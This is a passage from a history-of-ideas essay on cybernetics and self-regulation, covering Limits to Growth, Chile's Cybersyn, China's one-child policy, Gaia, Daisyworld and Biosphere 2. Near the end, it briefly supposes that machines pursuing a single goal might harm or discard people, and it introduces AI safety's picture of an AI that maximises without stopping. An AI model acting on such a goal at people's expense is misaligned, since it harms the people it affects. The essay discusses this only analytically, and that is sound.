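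Kevin Kelly, who had edited Brand's magazine and helped to plan the WELL, turned this experience into a general theory. In *Out of Control* (1994), he argued that beehives, economies and computer networks produce order from the bottom up, with many parts each following simple rules. In one of his examples, the computer-graphics pioneer Loren Carpenter gave a Las Vegas audience of about 5,000 people paddles that were red on one side and green on the other. A camera read the colours, and a computer averaged them to move the bats in the video game Pong. The two halves of the hall were soon playing each other well without anyone giving orders.

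Kelly borrowed from cybernetics and told the history of thermostats and steam governors at length, but he advised designers to keep their systems away from equilibrium. He also admitted that swarms are hard to predict, understand or control. His title, *Out of Control*, describes both this drawback and the appeal of such systems. The Pong game also shows how much a self-organising group may depend on its designer. Carpenter had chosen the game, the rule for combining the votes and what counted as a good shot. An audience would have found it harder to decide which game to play.

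### The Californian Ideology and Adam Curtis

In 1995 the British critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named the outlook that had grown up around these networks the "Californian Ideology". McCray (2017), in *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, quotes their definition of it as a mixture of "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies" and "the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". Barbrook and Cameron objected that its believers expected technology and free markets to liberate everyone, while ignoring the poor and the public money behind the technology. Their point about public money is easy to support, since Licklider's office belonged to the Pentagon, and McCray also credits decades of Cold War military spending with creating Silicon Valley.

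In the same year, Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that digital networks would replace hierarchies with collaboration between equals, as Turner (2019) recalls in *Machine Politics*. The prediction has not held up, and Turner finds it ironic that forms of communication designed to defeat authoritarians now help them.

The British film-maker Adam Curtis brought a version of this history to a large audience in 2011 with a three-part BBC series named after Brautigan's poem. In his telling, ecologists and cyberneticists came to see nature as a self-regulating machine, communes and computer entrepreneurs applied that picture to society, and people who believed in it lost the ability to recognise and resist power. In the second episode, he uses the communes as evidence. They tried to abolish hierarchy, but stronger personalities then dominated weaker ones,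 who had no accepted way to band together against them.

Curtis is broadly right about the communes, and his series joins ideas that specialists usually study separately. But he oversimplifies by tracing a single idea from scientists to hippies to Silicon Valley. Technoccult (2014) quotes Turner denying that "the hippies brought us computing". In Turner's account, the military and industrial research world of the 1940s produced both the computers and much of the counterculture's way of thinking.

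Turner also rejects the common story that business corrupted an originally pure movement. When Sun asked him in *from counterculture to cyberculture* how this corruption had happened, he replied that Brand had modelled his project on a shopping catalogue from the start. The New Communalists liked business and technology, and when their communes failed and they needed work, many took jobs in the computer industry. A belief in self-regulation may have made that move easier to justify, but it was not the only cause.

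Wiener and Bateson also fit poorly into a story in which cyberneticists taught people to trust self-regulation. Wiener had denied in 1948 that markets or large societies regulate themselves well. Bateson had more faith in nature's feedback loops, but he thought people were breaking them, and he told Brand in the early 1970s that there was already "some very bad thinking inside cybernetics". He was criticizing engineers who separated a system's inputs from its outputs and forgot that the two reconnect in the outside world.

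## Attempts to govern economies and populations by feedback

Bateson thought the desire for control was a sickness, but others who admired feedback wanted to use it to govern. In the 1970s, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled the whole world economy, and a British consultant linked Chile's nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago. By 1980, a Chinese missile scientist had calculated an ideal population for his country. All three projects borrowed directly from control engineering or cybernetics.

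### A model world that overshoots

Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, designed feedback controls for radar antennas and gun mounts during the Second World War. In the 1950s he began to apply the same mathematics to companies, whose inventories can swing when a factory responds late to changes in orders. He called the method *system dynamics*. In 1970 he presented a rough model of the world to the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, economists and industrialists worried about humanity's future. His younger colleagues developed the model, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) explained the results to the public.

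Their model, World3, tracks *stocks* such as population, factories, farmland and unused minerals, which build up or run down from year to year. About a hundred causal links connect its parts. The team took its numbers from world statistics where they existed and guessed the rest. They assumed, for example, that ten times as much pollution would hardly affect life expectancy but a hundred times as much would greatly shorten it.

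In the model, population and industry grow through two positive feedback loops, because more people have more children and factories make machinery for more factories. Deaths, worn-out machines, hunger, pollution and the rising cost of minerals counteract this growth. But much of this negative feedback comes late. Some pollutants take 20 years to cause a detectable cancer, and a population can keep growing for 70 years after couples stop having more than two children, because so many young people have yet to become parents.

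Such delays do little harm when growth is slow. Suppose pollution reaches an unsafe level, but the damage takes 20 years to appear and people reduce pollution only when they see it. If pollution grows by 1 per cent a year, it will be 22 per cent above that level when they act. If it grows by 7 per cent a year, as world industry did in the 1960s, it will be nearly four times that level.

Fast growth also uses up large reserves surprisingly quickly. If a mineral would last *S* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*, the mineral will last only *T* years, where

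T = ln(1 + rS) / r

The team assumed that the world had enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4 per cent a year, they would last 60 years. At that growth rate, twice the reserves would last 76 years, and ten times as much would last 115.

In the model's *standard run*, which assumes no major change in policy or values, resources run short first. Mining takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half the resources are gone, but 60 per cent by the time only a quarter remain. That leaves too little capital to replace worn-out factories, so industry shrinks, and farms and hospitals lose the supplies they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls sharply in the twenty-first century.

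The team then added better technology to the model. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse. With recycling and a three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output as well, food ran short. Higher farm yields solved that problem, but industry then grew fourfold, which cancelled the cut in pollution. Even with perfect birth control, growth ended before 2100.

World3 therefore behaves unlike the balance of nature that many environmentalists believed in. Its negative feedback stops growth by raising the death rate. Meadows and colleagues concluded that people could avoid a collapse only by setting their own limits in advance.

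*The Limits to Growth* (1972) proposed a "global equilibrium" in which population and capital stay constant. In one version, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment equals depreciation from 1990, while people recycle more and spend more on food, health and education. Average income settles at about 1,800 dollars, which was half the American average at the time and three times the world average.

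Meadows and colleagues admitted that they had used their own values to judge which outcomes were "better". They wanted a world that would not collapse and could meet everyone's basic needs. They left each society to choose its levels of population and wealth according to its values, but did not explain how billions of people would agree on them. According to Solow (1973), in *Is the end of the world at hand?*, Forrester wanted about a hundred of the world's most gifted people to spend ten years analysing the problem of world equilibrium.

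*The Limits to Growth* also promised something close to harmony, arguing that equality and justice would develop more easily once growth had stopped. Its World3 model cannot support this claim, because it contains only global averages and leaves out politics and the distribution of wealth.

### What economists and later data made of it

Economists objected mainly to how the model treats technology. The team let each technology improve once, by a fixed factor, while industry could grow every year. At 7 per cent growth, output quadruples in about 20 years, which cancels a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

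The American economist William Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, showed how much depends on this choice. In his much simpler model, living standards rise if

h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

Here *h* is the yearly rate of technological improvement, *n* is population growth, and *μ* is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. The weights reflect how much land and natural resources contribute to production. If *n* is 1 per cent and *μ* is 0.5 per cent, technology has to improve by more than 0.25 per cent a year. In developed countries it had improved by 1 to 2 per cent.

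A group at the University of Sussex had made a similar objection in its 1973 book *Models of Doom*. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, an article in American Scientist, calls the book the most carefully argued rebuttal. The group found that adding small yearly improvements in mining, farming and pollution control to the model could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

Nordhaus's formula also rests on a strong assumption, that labour and machinery can replace scarce resources without limit. If an economy cannot do without some resource, only technology that saves that resource will prevent a decline. Nordhaus accepted this, and added that prices can signal an absolute shortage but cannot prevent one. He concluded that only evidence about the real economy could settle the argument.

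Nordhaus also found the proposed target hard to interpret. A 1992 sequel to the book recommended an industrial output of 350 dollars per person and said this could provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus thought it would mean living standards like those of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure referred to consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus calculated that this still implied a national income of about 1,900 dollars per person, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries.

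Later comparisons with data have been more favourable to the model than the economists were. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, the Australian researcher Graham Turner (2008) found that data from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run best. In 2000, food per person was within about 5 per cent of the model's figure, and industrial output per person was within 15 per cent. He also corrected the common claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000.

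But the world economy was still growing in 2000 in every scenario, so this match supports the model's account of growth more than its account of collapse. The resource estimates hardly test the model, because they put the share of original resources remaining in 2000 between 76 and 91 per cent, a range wide enough to fit all three scenarios that Graham Turner compared.

Gaya Herrington extended the comparison to 2019 in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), using a later version of World3. Two scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes exceptional technological progress and ends in only a moderate decline. Herrington could not tell which was more likely, because they diverge mostly after 2020. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted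 worst.

Economists still disagree about growth. eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* describes a recent article, signed by Thomas Piketty and Joseph Stiglitz, that called growth a "doomed strategy". Philippe Aghion and Simon Johnson, by contrast, blame Europe's relative decline on too little innovation.

### Running Chile's factories by telex

In July 1971, the British cybernetician Stafford Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a young engineer working for Chile's new socialist president, Salvador Allende. Flores wrote that he could now apply Beer's ideas on a national scale, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012). The government was taking over companies faster than it could find people to run them, and its production statistics arrived months late. Beer went to Santiago that November and began to design what became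 Project Cybersyn.

Beer relied on requisite variety, Ashby's law that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A ministry cannot have an answer ready for everything that might go wrong in hundreds of factories, so the factories have to solve most problems themselves. Beer's *viable system model*, which he based loosely on the human nervous system, divides an organisation into five parts:

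1. Units that do the work, such as factories.
2. Coordination between units, for example so that two factories don't need the same lorries on the same day.
3. Day-to-day management of the whole, including the sharing out of money and materials.
4. Study of the outside world and the future.
5. Policy, which decides what the organisation is for.

Each working unit contains the same five parts on a smaller scale. A factory is therefore a complete organisation within its industry, as the industry is within the national economy.

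Beer later said that when he explained the model to Allende, he was about to say that the fifth part was the president when Allende said that it was the people. But Cybersyn had no working method for the people to set policy. Beer proposed dials that viewers at home could use to show how they felt about a political broadcast, but the government never introduced them.

Factories reported figures such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. Beer compared what a factory was producing (its *actuality*) with what it could produce using its existing resources (its *capability*) and what it could produce after investment (its *potentiality*). From these he calculated

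productivity = actuality / capability

latency = capability / potentiality

performance = productivity × latency

Suppose a cement plant makes 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 with its present equipment, and could make 100 with a new kiln. Its productivity is 0.75 (60/80), its latency 0.8 (80/100) and its performance 0.6 (60/100). Low productivity suggests a problem with how the plant is run, while low latency suggests a need for investment.

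Chile had few computers, so factories sent their figures to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. A statistical program called Cyberstride then classified each unusual figure as a brief exception, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. If the change seemed important, the factory received an alert. The alert was to go to the next level of management only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time.

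The best-known part of Cybersyn was its operations room, where seven people could sit in swivel chairs and change the displays on the walls by pressing buttons in the armrests. Designers drew the slides by hand, although the room looked automatic. Cybersyn also included an economic simulator written in a programming language from Forrester's group at MIT, so the project drew on ideas from system dynamics as well as from Ashby.

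Medina stresses that Chile never fully implemented the system. The telex network was in daily use, and Cyberstride processed figures from some of the factories. But the simulator remained an experiment, and the government never used the operations room to run the economy.

The telex network proved most useful in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores and his colleagues set up a command centre, where up to 2,000 messages a day helped them find out which goods were scarce, which roads were open and where lorries were available. Better routing could hardly make one lorry do the work of 200, though in popular accounts the government got by with 200 loyal lorries while 40,000 were on strike. Volunteers also moved goods, and workers kept factories open when managers stayed away. The strike ended in November, after Allende brought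 military officers into his cabinet.

Beer insisted that Cybersyn would protect workers' freedom, because higher officials would intervene only when a factory could not solve its own problem. Critics saw it as a tool for central control. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) says Cybersyn's purpose was to let "powerful men" make decisions about production, labour and transport.

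Beer's rules protected the factories only as long as the government obeyed them. A minister could still use the telex network to demand figures at once and send orders back, and during the strike the network was valuable because it let the centre coordinate the response. The engineers who modelled the factories usually consulted managers rather than workers, though Beer had wanted workers to take part. In 1973 he complained that the government was adopting his tools without changing how it was organised.

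Nobody can tell whether Cybersyn would have improved production. It covered only nationalised companies, and it could not stop the inflation and shortages that were turning many Chileans against the government. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended with his government.

### A missile scientist's target for China

Song Jian gained access to a much more powerful government. A *Science* article reproduced in the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a Soviet-trained military scientist and cybernetics specialist. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser.

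In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song was the scientific architect of China's one-child policy. Between 1978 and 1980, he adapted the Club of Rome's work to China and persuaded its leaders that they needed a drastic limit on births. Mao's campaigns had badly damaged the social sciences, while defence scientists still had computers and prestige. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, against the common view that they came from communist ideology.

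Song's group began with the number of people of each age and the chance that they would survive another year. They calculated the number of births, *B*, from a formula that amounts to

B = β Σ h(a) w(a)

Here *w(a)* is the number of women aged *a*, *h(a)* is the share of her children that a woman has at that age, and *β* is the average number of children per woman. A government cannot change how many women were born 25 years ago, but Song thought it could change *β*, much as a guidance system steers a missile.

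His group projected that, at three children per woman, China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. At 2.3, the rate they used for 1978, it would have about 2.1 billion. If the average fell to one child by 1985, the population would peak at about 1.05 billion early in the twenty-first century and fall to 370 million by 2080.

They also calculated that China's ideal population in a century would be 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of its population in 1980. They based this target on estimates of how many people the country's food, water and economy could support at a high standard of living. These estimates involved far more guesswork than the calculations of births. China now has about 1.4 billion people, twice Song's ideal, and they are on average much richer and better fed than in 1980.

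When Meadows and colleagues set births equal to deaths in World3, they called the rule an experimental device, "not necessarily a political recommendation", but Song turned a similar exercise into a plan for real families.

In September 1980, the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child and repeating the goal of keeping the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. Officials divided the national goal into local quotas, required couples to have a birth permit and fined those who had children without one. In 1983, doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced.

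Song's equations did not include a family's reasons for wanting children. Many rural couples resisted the one-child rule because they needed sons to work the land and support them in old age. After 1984 the government relaxed the rule, and most provinces eventually allowed rural couples a second child if their first was a girl. Many couples used scans and abortions to ensure they had a son. By 2010, about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal ratio of about 106.

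China's population in 2000 exceeded the government's target by more than 60 million, although the average number of children per woman had fallen below two during the 1990s. Marketplace (2010) reported that officials still said the one-child policy had worked, but that many couples no longer wanted even two children. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but the population began to shrink in 2022.

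It is hard to say how much of this decline the one-child policy caused. Births had already fallen from nearly six per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families that was also often coercive. In Thailand, births per woman fell from more than five to about two between 1970 and 1990 without a one-child rule.

### How much did Song matter?

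Some scholars think Greenhalgh overstates Song's influence on the policy. The demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Gu Baochang argued in 2013 that its origins were mainly political. After Mao's death, the party needed economic success to restore its authority, and its leaders blamed population growth for poverty. Deng Xiaoping wanted to raise income per person quickly, and every additional birth seemed to make that harder.

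The order of events supports them. Senior leaders were calling for one-child families in 1979, before Song's projections appeared in the national press in early 1980, so he cannot have invented the idea. But his projections made a softer policy look reckless, and so he may have helped turn a slogan into a rule for nearly everyone. Greenhalgh's evidence is strongest for this narrower claim.

At the time, Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a party school in Shanxi province, proposed the alternative of letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. The government rejected this as national policy but let him try it in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, from 1985. Over the following years, Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole. One county is weak evidence, but the result suggests the government could have slowed population growth with a much less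 intrusive rule.

### Who could reject the target

In all three projects, the mathematics could show what followed from a target but could not justify it. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged this and published their assumptions, so critics could change them and rerun the model. Governments could also ignore the proposed equilibrium, which protected the public from a mistaken target but would not protect them from a collapse if the warning was right.

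Chileans could oppose Allende's aims in Congress, in the press, at the polls and through strikes. Cybersyn did not take these powers away, but it added little to them, since engineers and managers mostly decided what to measure in a factory. Beer's rule that a factory should receive the first alert did give the people there time to act before their superiors did.

Chinese couples had almost no legal way to reject the one-child rule, so many hid births. Local officials often helped, because they could lose promotions if they reported too many. By the 1990s, hidden births had made the statistics so unreliable that demographers disagreed about how far the birth rate had fallen. Wiener had warned that a large society could not count on honest information about itself. The penalties meant to correct the birth rate led people to hide the figures needed to tell whether the correction had gone too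 far. The government kept the policy for more than twenty years after the birth rate fell below about two children per woman, the level that keeps a population steady.

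## Gaia and Biosphere 2 as tests of self-regulation

Song Jian, Stafford Beer and the modellers at MIT all needed somebody to choose a target. In the early 1970s, the British chemist James Lovelock and the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis proposed that the Earth had kept itself fit for life for more than three billion years without anyone setting a target. They named this the Gaia hypothesis, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. It is the most scientific form of the hope for harmony, because other people can check its claims about gases, temperatures and rocks. The closest thing to an experiment on that hope began in Arizona in 1991, when eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2 with thousands of other species for two years.

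### Weak and strong versions of Gaia

Lovelock came to the idea in the 1960s while advising NASA on how to look for life on Mars. He realised that a planet's air might reveal whether anything lived there. Oxygen and methane react with each other, so both remain in the Earth's atmosphere only because organisms keep replacing them. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) calculated that the mixture is about 30 powers of ten from chemical equilibrium.

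Lovelock and Margulis also pointed out that the sun had grown at least 30 per cent brighter since life began. With air like today's, the early Earth would have averaged about −5 °C, yet they found no sign in the rocks that the oceans had ever frozen. (Geologists have since found evidence that ice reached the tropics at least twice.) They suggested that life had taken control of the environment early on. They described the biosphere as an "active adaptive control system" and named cybernetics among the sciences they were using, so their borrowing from cybernetics is documented.

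New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia hypothesis* lists six versions of the hypothesis. The weakest is only that life strongly influences the air, oceans and climate. Homeostatic Gaia is the stronger claim that this influence keeps conditions stable. Optimising Gaia is the claim that life makes conditions better for itself, which comes close to the ideal of harmony.

Lovelock moved between stronger and weaker versions of the Gaia hypothesis. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, quotes him and a colleague as saying in 1982 that life keeps the climate "at an optimum". Lovelock (1989) wrote only of a state "tolerable for the biota", and by 1995 he called the original hypothesis wrong. Hardly anyone now disputes the weakest version, that life affects its environment. Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour, in *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, report that organisms produced almost all the oxygen in the air,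 and that without life there would be 10 to 100 times as much carbon dioxide.

### How daisies could steady a planet

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle attacked the Gaia hypothesis in 1981 in *The CoEvolution Quarterly*, Stewart Brand's magazine. He could not see how natural selection would favour an organism for an effect on the climate that nothing would feel for thousands of generations. Richard Dawkins added that selection could not have shaped the Earth as a whole, because planets do not reproduce.

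Lovelock replied with a model called Daisyworld, and Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, set out its equations. Only two kinds of daisy grow on this imaginary planet. Black daisies have an *albedo* of 0.25, which means that they reflect a quarter of the sunlight that reaches them. White daisies have an albedo of 0.75 and bare ground 0.5. Both kinds grow fastest at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. At a local temperature *T*, their growth rate is

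β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

If *a* is the fraction of the planet that one colour covers, then

da/dt = a(xβ − γ)

Here *x* is the fraction that is still bare and *γ* is the death rate, 0.3. The planet radiates as much heat as it absorbs, which determines its temperature *Tₚ*:

σ(Tₚ + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

*A* is the planet's average albedo, *L* is the brightness of the sun, and *σ* and *S* are constants. Dark patches are warmer than light ones. A patch with albedo *Aᵢ* has a temperature of about

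Tᵢ = Tₚ + 20(A − Aᵢ)

so black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones.

When both colours have stopped spreading and shrinking, *xβ* equals *γ* for each, and since they share the same bare ground, they must grow at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical, so two patches 10 degrees apart can grow equally fast only if one is 5 degrees above the optimum and the other 5 degrees below it. The black daisies must therefore be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. If the sun brightens, the black daisies move further from the optimum and the white ones move closer to it. White daisies then replace black ones, and the planet reflects more sunlight until both local temperatures return to their earlier values.

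The equations give these steady states:

| Brightness of the sun (*L*) | Temperature without life | Temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 25 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 22 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20 °C | 10% | 58% |

Daisyworld cools slightly as its sun brightens, because cool white patches replace warm black ones. No part of the planet measures the temperature or stores a target for it.

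In *Daisyworld*, both colours of daisy survive while the sun's luminosity, *L*, is between about 0.75 and 1.38, according to Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008). Above that range, only white daisies remain and the planet starts to warm. With Watson and Lovelock's numbers, white daisies keep the planet at 31 °C when *L* reaches 1.56, but a slightly higher *L* kills them all. Heat slows their growth, bare ground spreads, and the darker ground absorbs more heat, until the temperature reaches 62 °C. The sun would then have to dim until *L* fell to about 1.22 before white daisies could spread again.

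Just before this collapse, flowers still cover 64 per cent of the planet, compared with 67 per cent when the sun was much dimmer. Someone watching only the flowers would get almost no warning, as with the insects in Holling's forests.

Watson and Lovelock also tried to make the regulation fail by letting white clouds form over the black daisies, so that both colours cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature steady. Watson and Lovelock concluded that regulation comes from the peaked growth curve, whether life warms or cools the planet.

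Daisyworld shows that regulation needs neither foresight nor competition between planets, but it is weaker evidence for harmony. While both colours survive, the black daisies are too hot and heat the planet further as they spread, and the white ones are too cold and cool it further. The temperature is stable because each colour makes conditions worse for itself as it spreads. Watson and Lovelock also gave both colours the same optimum temperature, which fixed the temperatures to which the system returns.

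### Does the real Earth work like this?

In Daisyworld, a daisy that warms or cools itself also warms or cools the planet, so selection among daisies also regulates the climate. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that is not particularly common in nature. It matters because, as Kirchner explains, a trait that improves the air all organisms share benefits those without it as much as those with it, so selection does not favor it. A trait that helps its owner can spread just as easily when it damages the shared air.

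Defenders answered part of this objection by letting the daisies evolve. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that random mutation and natural selection could extend the range over which Daisyworld regulates its temperature. But if daisies can quickly evolve to prefer higher temperatures, they adapt to a hot planet instead of cooling it. Lenton and colleagues accept that, for regulation to work, the traits that alter the environment must evolve faster than the organisms' preferences. Kirchner thinks real organisms mostly fit their surroundings because those that did not fit died out. Rainforest trees help to make the forest wet, but the forest did not become wet because wetness suits them.

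Delay can also destabilise Daisyworld. Wood and colleagues describe a version in which growth depends on past temperatures. If the delay is longer than about 1/[γ(1 − γ)], where γ is the death rate, the temperature can oscillate forever. At a death rate of 0.3, this threshold is about 4.8 time units.

The evidence from the Earth itself is mixed. In 1987 Lovelock and three colleagues proposed that plankton act as a thermostat by releasing a sulphur gas that brightens clouds and cools the sea. Ice cores later suggested that the gas was more abundant in ice ages, when it would have made a cold planet colder. Carbon dioxide and methane were scarcer then, which also cooled the planet.

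Kirchner also cites an estimate by the climate researcher Daniel Lashof that living things amplify global warming overall. If a feedback returns a fraction *g* of any warming as further warming, the total warming is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original. Lashof put *g* at 0.08 to 0.44 for biological feedbacks, which on their own would turn one degree of warming into 1.1 to 1.8 degrees. Kirchner admits that the uncertainties are large.

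His argument about carbon dioxide is less fair. He notes that a 35 per cent rise in the gas had increased the carbon uptake of land ecosystems by only about 2 per cent. But the natural flows are so large that such small changes, on land and at sea, absorb about half of what people emit, which slows the rise but does not hold the level steady.

A better candidate for a thermostat works over hundreds of thousands of years. Warmth and rain speed up the reaction of carbon dioxide with rocks, which removes the gas from the air and cools the planet. The reaction would also happen on a lifeless planet, but plants speed it up, and Lenton and colleagues argue that life therefore strengthens the thermostat. They add that examples of destabilisation do not refute Gaia, just as cancer does not show that a body lacks self-regulation. This is reasonable, but a theory that allows both stabilising and destabilising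 effects has to predict when each will occur, or no observation could count against it.

Lenton and colleagues also describe two ways regulation could arise on a single planet. In *sequential selection*, life repeatedly disrupts its environment and recovers from the survivors, until a lasting arrangement arises by chance. In *selection by survival alone*, whatever has lasted longest has had the most time to acquire further stabilising features. Doolittle, who had criticised the Gaia hypothesis in 1981, developed this second idea. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also explains adaptation by variation and persistence, though it says this adds little to the analysis of Daisyworld.

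These proposals remove the objection that no mechanism is possible, but regulation is hard to distinguish from luck with only one inhabited planet to study. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018) simulated many planets with microbes. On some of them, life either died out early or lasted indefinitely, so a planet where it lasted would look well regulated to its inhabitants. Astronomers may eventually find enough living planets to compare, which is one reason for the renewed interest in Gaia that *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) describes. For now, whether life stabilises the Earth remains an open question, and there is little support for the stronger claim that life optimises it.

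A stable Earth would not necessarily suit any particular species. When microbes filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, they poisoned the organisms that had dominated until then. Kirchner points out that life as a whole tolerates a temperature range of more than 60 degrees, so conditions can remain habitable for some organisms while killing others.

### Two years inside Biosphere 2

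John Allen and his friends named their building Biosphere 2 because they counted the Earth as the first biosphere. They hoped to learn how people could live on other planets and take better care of this one. Since 1969 they had run a theatre company and a ranch in New Mexico much like the communes of the time. Peter Pearce, who had worked with Buckminster Fuller, designed the building's steel frame, and Ed Bass, heir to a Texas oil fortune, paid most of the roughly $150 million cost. Fuller clearly influenced the group, but its link to cybernetics is looser.

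Biosphere 2 covers 1.27 hectares near Oracle, Arizona. Its glass enclosed a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a mangrove swamp, a small ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. A steel liner sealed the ground, and two large chambers with flexible roofs let the air expand on hot days without breaking the glass. Four women and four men entered on 26 September 1991.

Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from about 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent in 16 months, as the geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues reported in the journal *Eos* in 1994. The designers had filled the building with soil rich in organic matter, and its microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants produced it.

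This left a puzzle, because microbes release about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use. The loss should have produced about 70,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, enough to make people unconscious. According to Mark Nelson, one of the eight residents, the level peaked at around 4,500. Severinghaus and colleagues found the missing gas in the concrete walls, where it had reacted with calcium hydroxide:

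CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Plants could not turn the carbon dioxide trapped in Biosphere 2's concrete back into oxygen. The concrete protected the residents from carbon dioxide poisoning, but it also hid the most obvious sign that microbes were consuming oxygen faster than the plants produced it.

By January 1993, the air inside Biosphere 2 had about as little oxygen as air at an altitude of 4,000 metres. Some residents were exhausted and slept badly, so the managers pumped in oxygen.

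The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman reviewed Biosphere 2 in *Science* in 1996. They reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with all the pollinating insects, so most of the plants would eventually die out too. Ants and cockroaches flourished. Cohen and Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a system that provides what natural ecosystems give people for free.

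Defenders of Biosphere 2 reply that critics judged an experiment as if it were a stunt. Nelson argues that the designers deliberately included more species than they expected to survive, and that the residents grew about four-fifths of their own food. Howard Odum, who had drawn ecosystems as circuits, complained in 1996 that journalists had treated the project as a contest to see how long the doors could stay shut. He thought the managers acted as scientists should when they measured, modelled and corrected a problem. Workers sealed the concrete before a second crew moved in, and that crew lived inside for six months in 1994 without extra oxygen, until a management dispute ended their stay. Researchers later used the building's ocean to show that corals build their skeletons more slowly as carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic.

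Biosphere 2 was a useful experiment, as its defenders say, because nobody would have noticed the soil's effect on oxygen in the open air. But it is evidence against the hope that a rich mixture of species will settle into a balance that suits people. Even a success could not have proved that hope right, because engineers cooled the building from outside and the residents constantly weeded and harvested. The residents also split into two hostile groups of four.

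Biosphere 2 provides much less evidence about Gaia. Carbon dioxide stayed in its air for only a few days before plants took it up, compared with several years in the Earth's atmosphere, so an imbalance that would take a very long time to matter outside became dangerous within months. The experiment was also too short for the repeated failures and recoveries on which sequential selection depends.

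### Would machines need us to keep the Earth cool?

Lovelock applied Gaia to artificial intelligence in his 2019 book *Novacene*. He predicted that today's AI systems would give rise to electronic beings that design and build themselves. He called them cyborgs, a word that Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960 as short for "cybernetic organisms".

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, James Lovelock explains why he does not fear cyborgs. He argues that as the sun grows hotter, they will need "us and the whole organic world" because living things keep the planet cool. He concludes that people and machines will not go to war and that "Gaia will keep the peace."

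The conclusion does not follow, even if life keeps the Earth cool. Plants, plankton and microbes do nearly all of the cooling, and did so for billions of years before people existed. People are currently warming the planet. A machine whose only goal was to keep the Earth cool would have a reason to protect forests and plankton, but might treat people as part of the problem.

Machines may not need living things for long either. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock expected cyborgs to use other cooling methods too. A machine able to put a sunshade in orbit would depend less on plankton. It would also have plenty of time to build one. Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* estimates that the sun will overwhelm life's ability to compensate in about a billion years.

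A planet cool enough for machines could still be deadly for people. Unlike electronics, people need food, fresh water and air with enough oxygen, as the residents of Biosphere 2 discovered.

Lovelock's details are also less reassuring than his conclusion. He wrote that the cyborgs would need us "initially at least", much as Licklider had qualified his account of the partnership between people and computers. He imagined cyborgs exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants, and he thought the new age would end nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth.

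Biosphere 2 gives his argument some support. If living systems are as hard to replace as Cohen and Tilman found, a careful machine that depended on them would not destroy them before it had tested a substitute. That would protect people only if the machine needed them to preserve the forests and plankton, or for something else that only people could provide.

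## How AI safety began from runaway growth and maximisation instead of equilibrium

Lovelock expected peace between people and machines because both would need a stable planet. The people who founded the field of AI safety in the early 2000s began with nearly the opposite, a machine whose abilities keep growing and whose goal never gives it a reason to stop. They took little of this directly from cybernetics. Artificial intelligence had by then been separate from cybernetics for almost fifty years, partly because one of its founders wanted to keep the two subjects apart.

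### Why McCarthy avoided the word "cybernetics"

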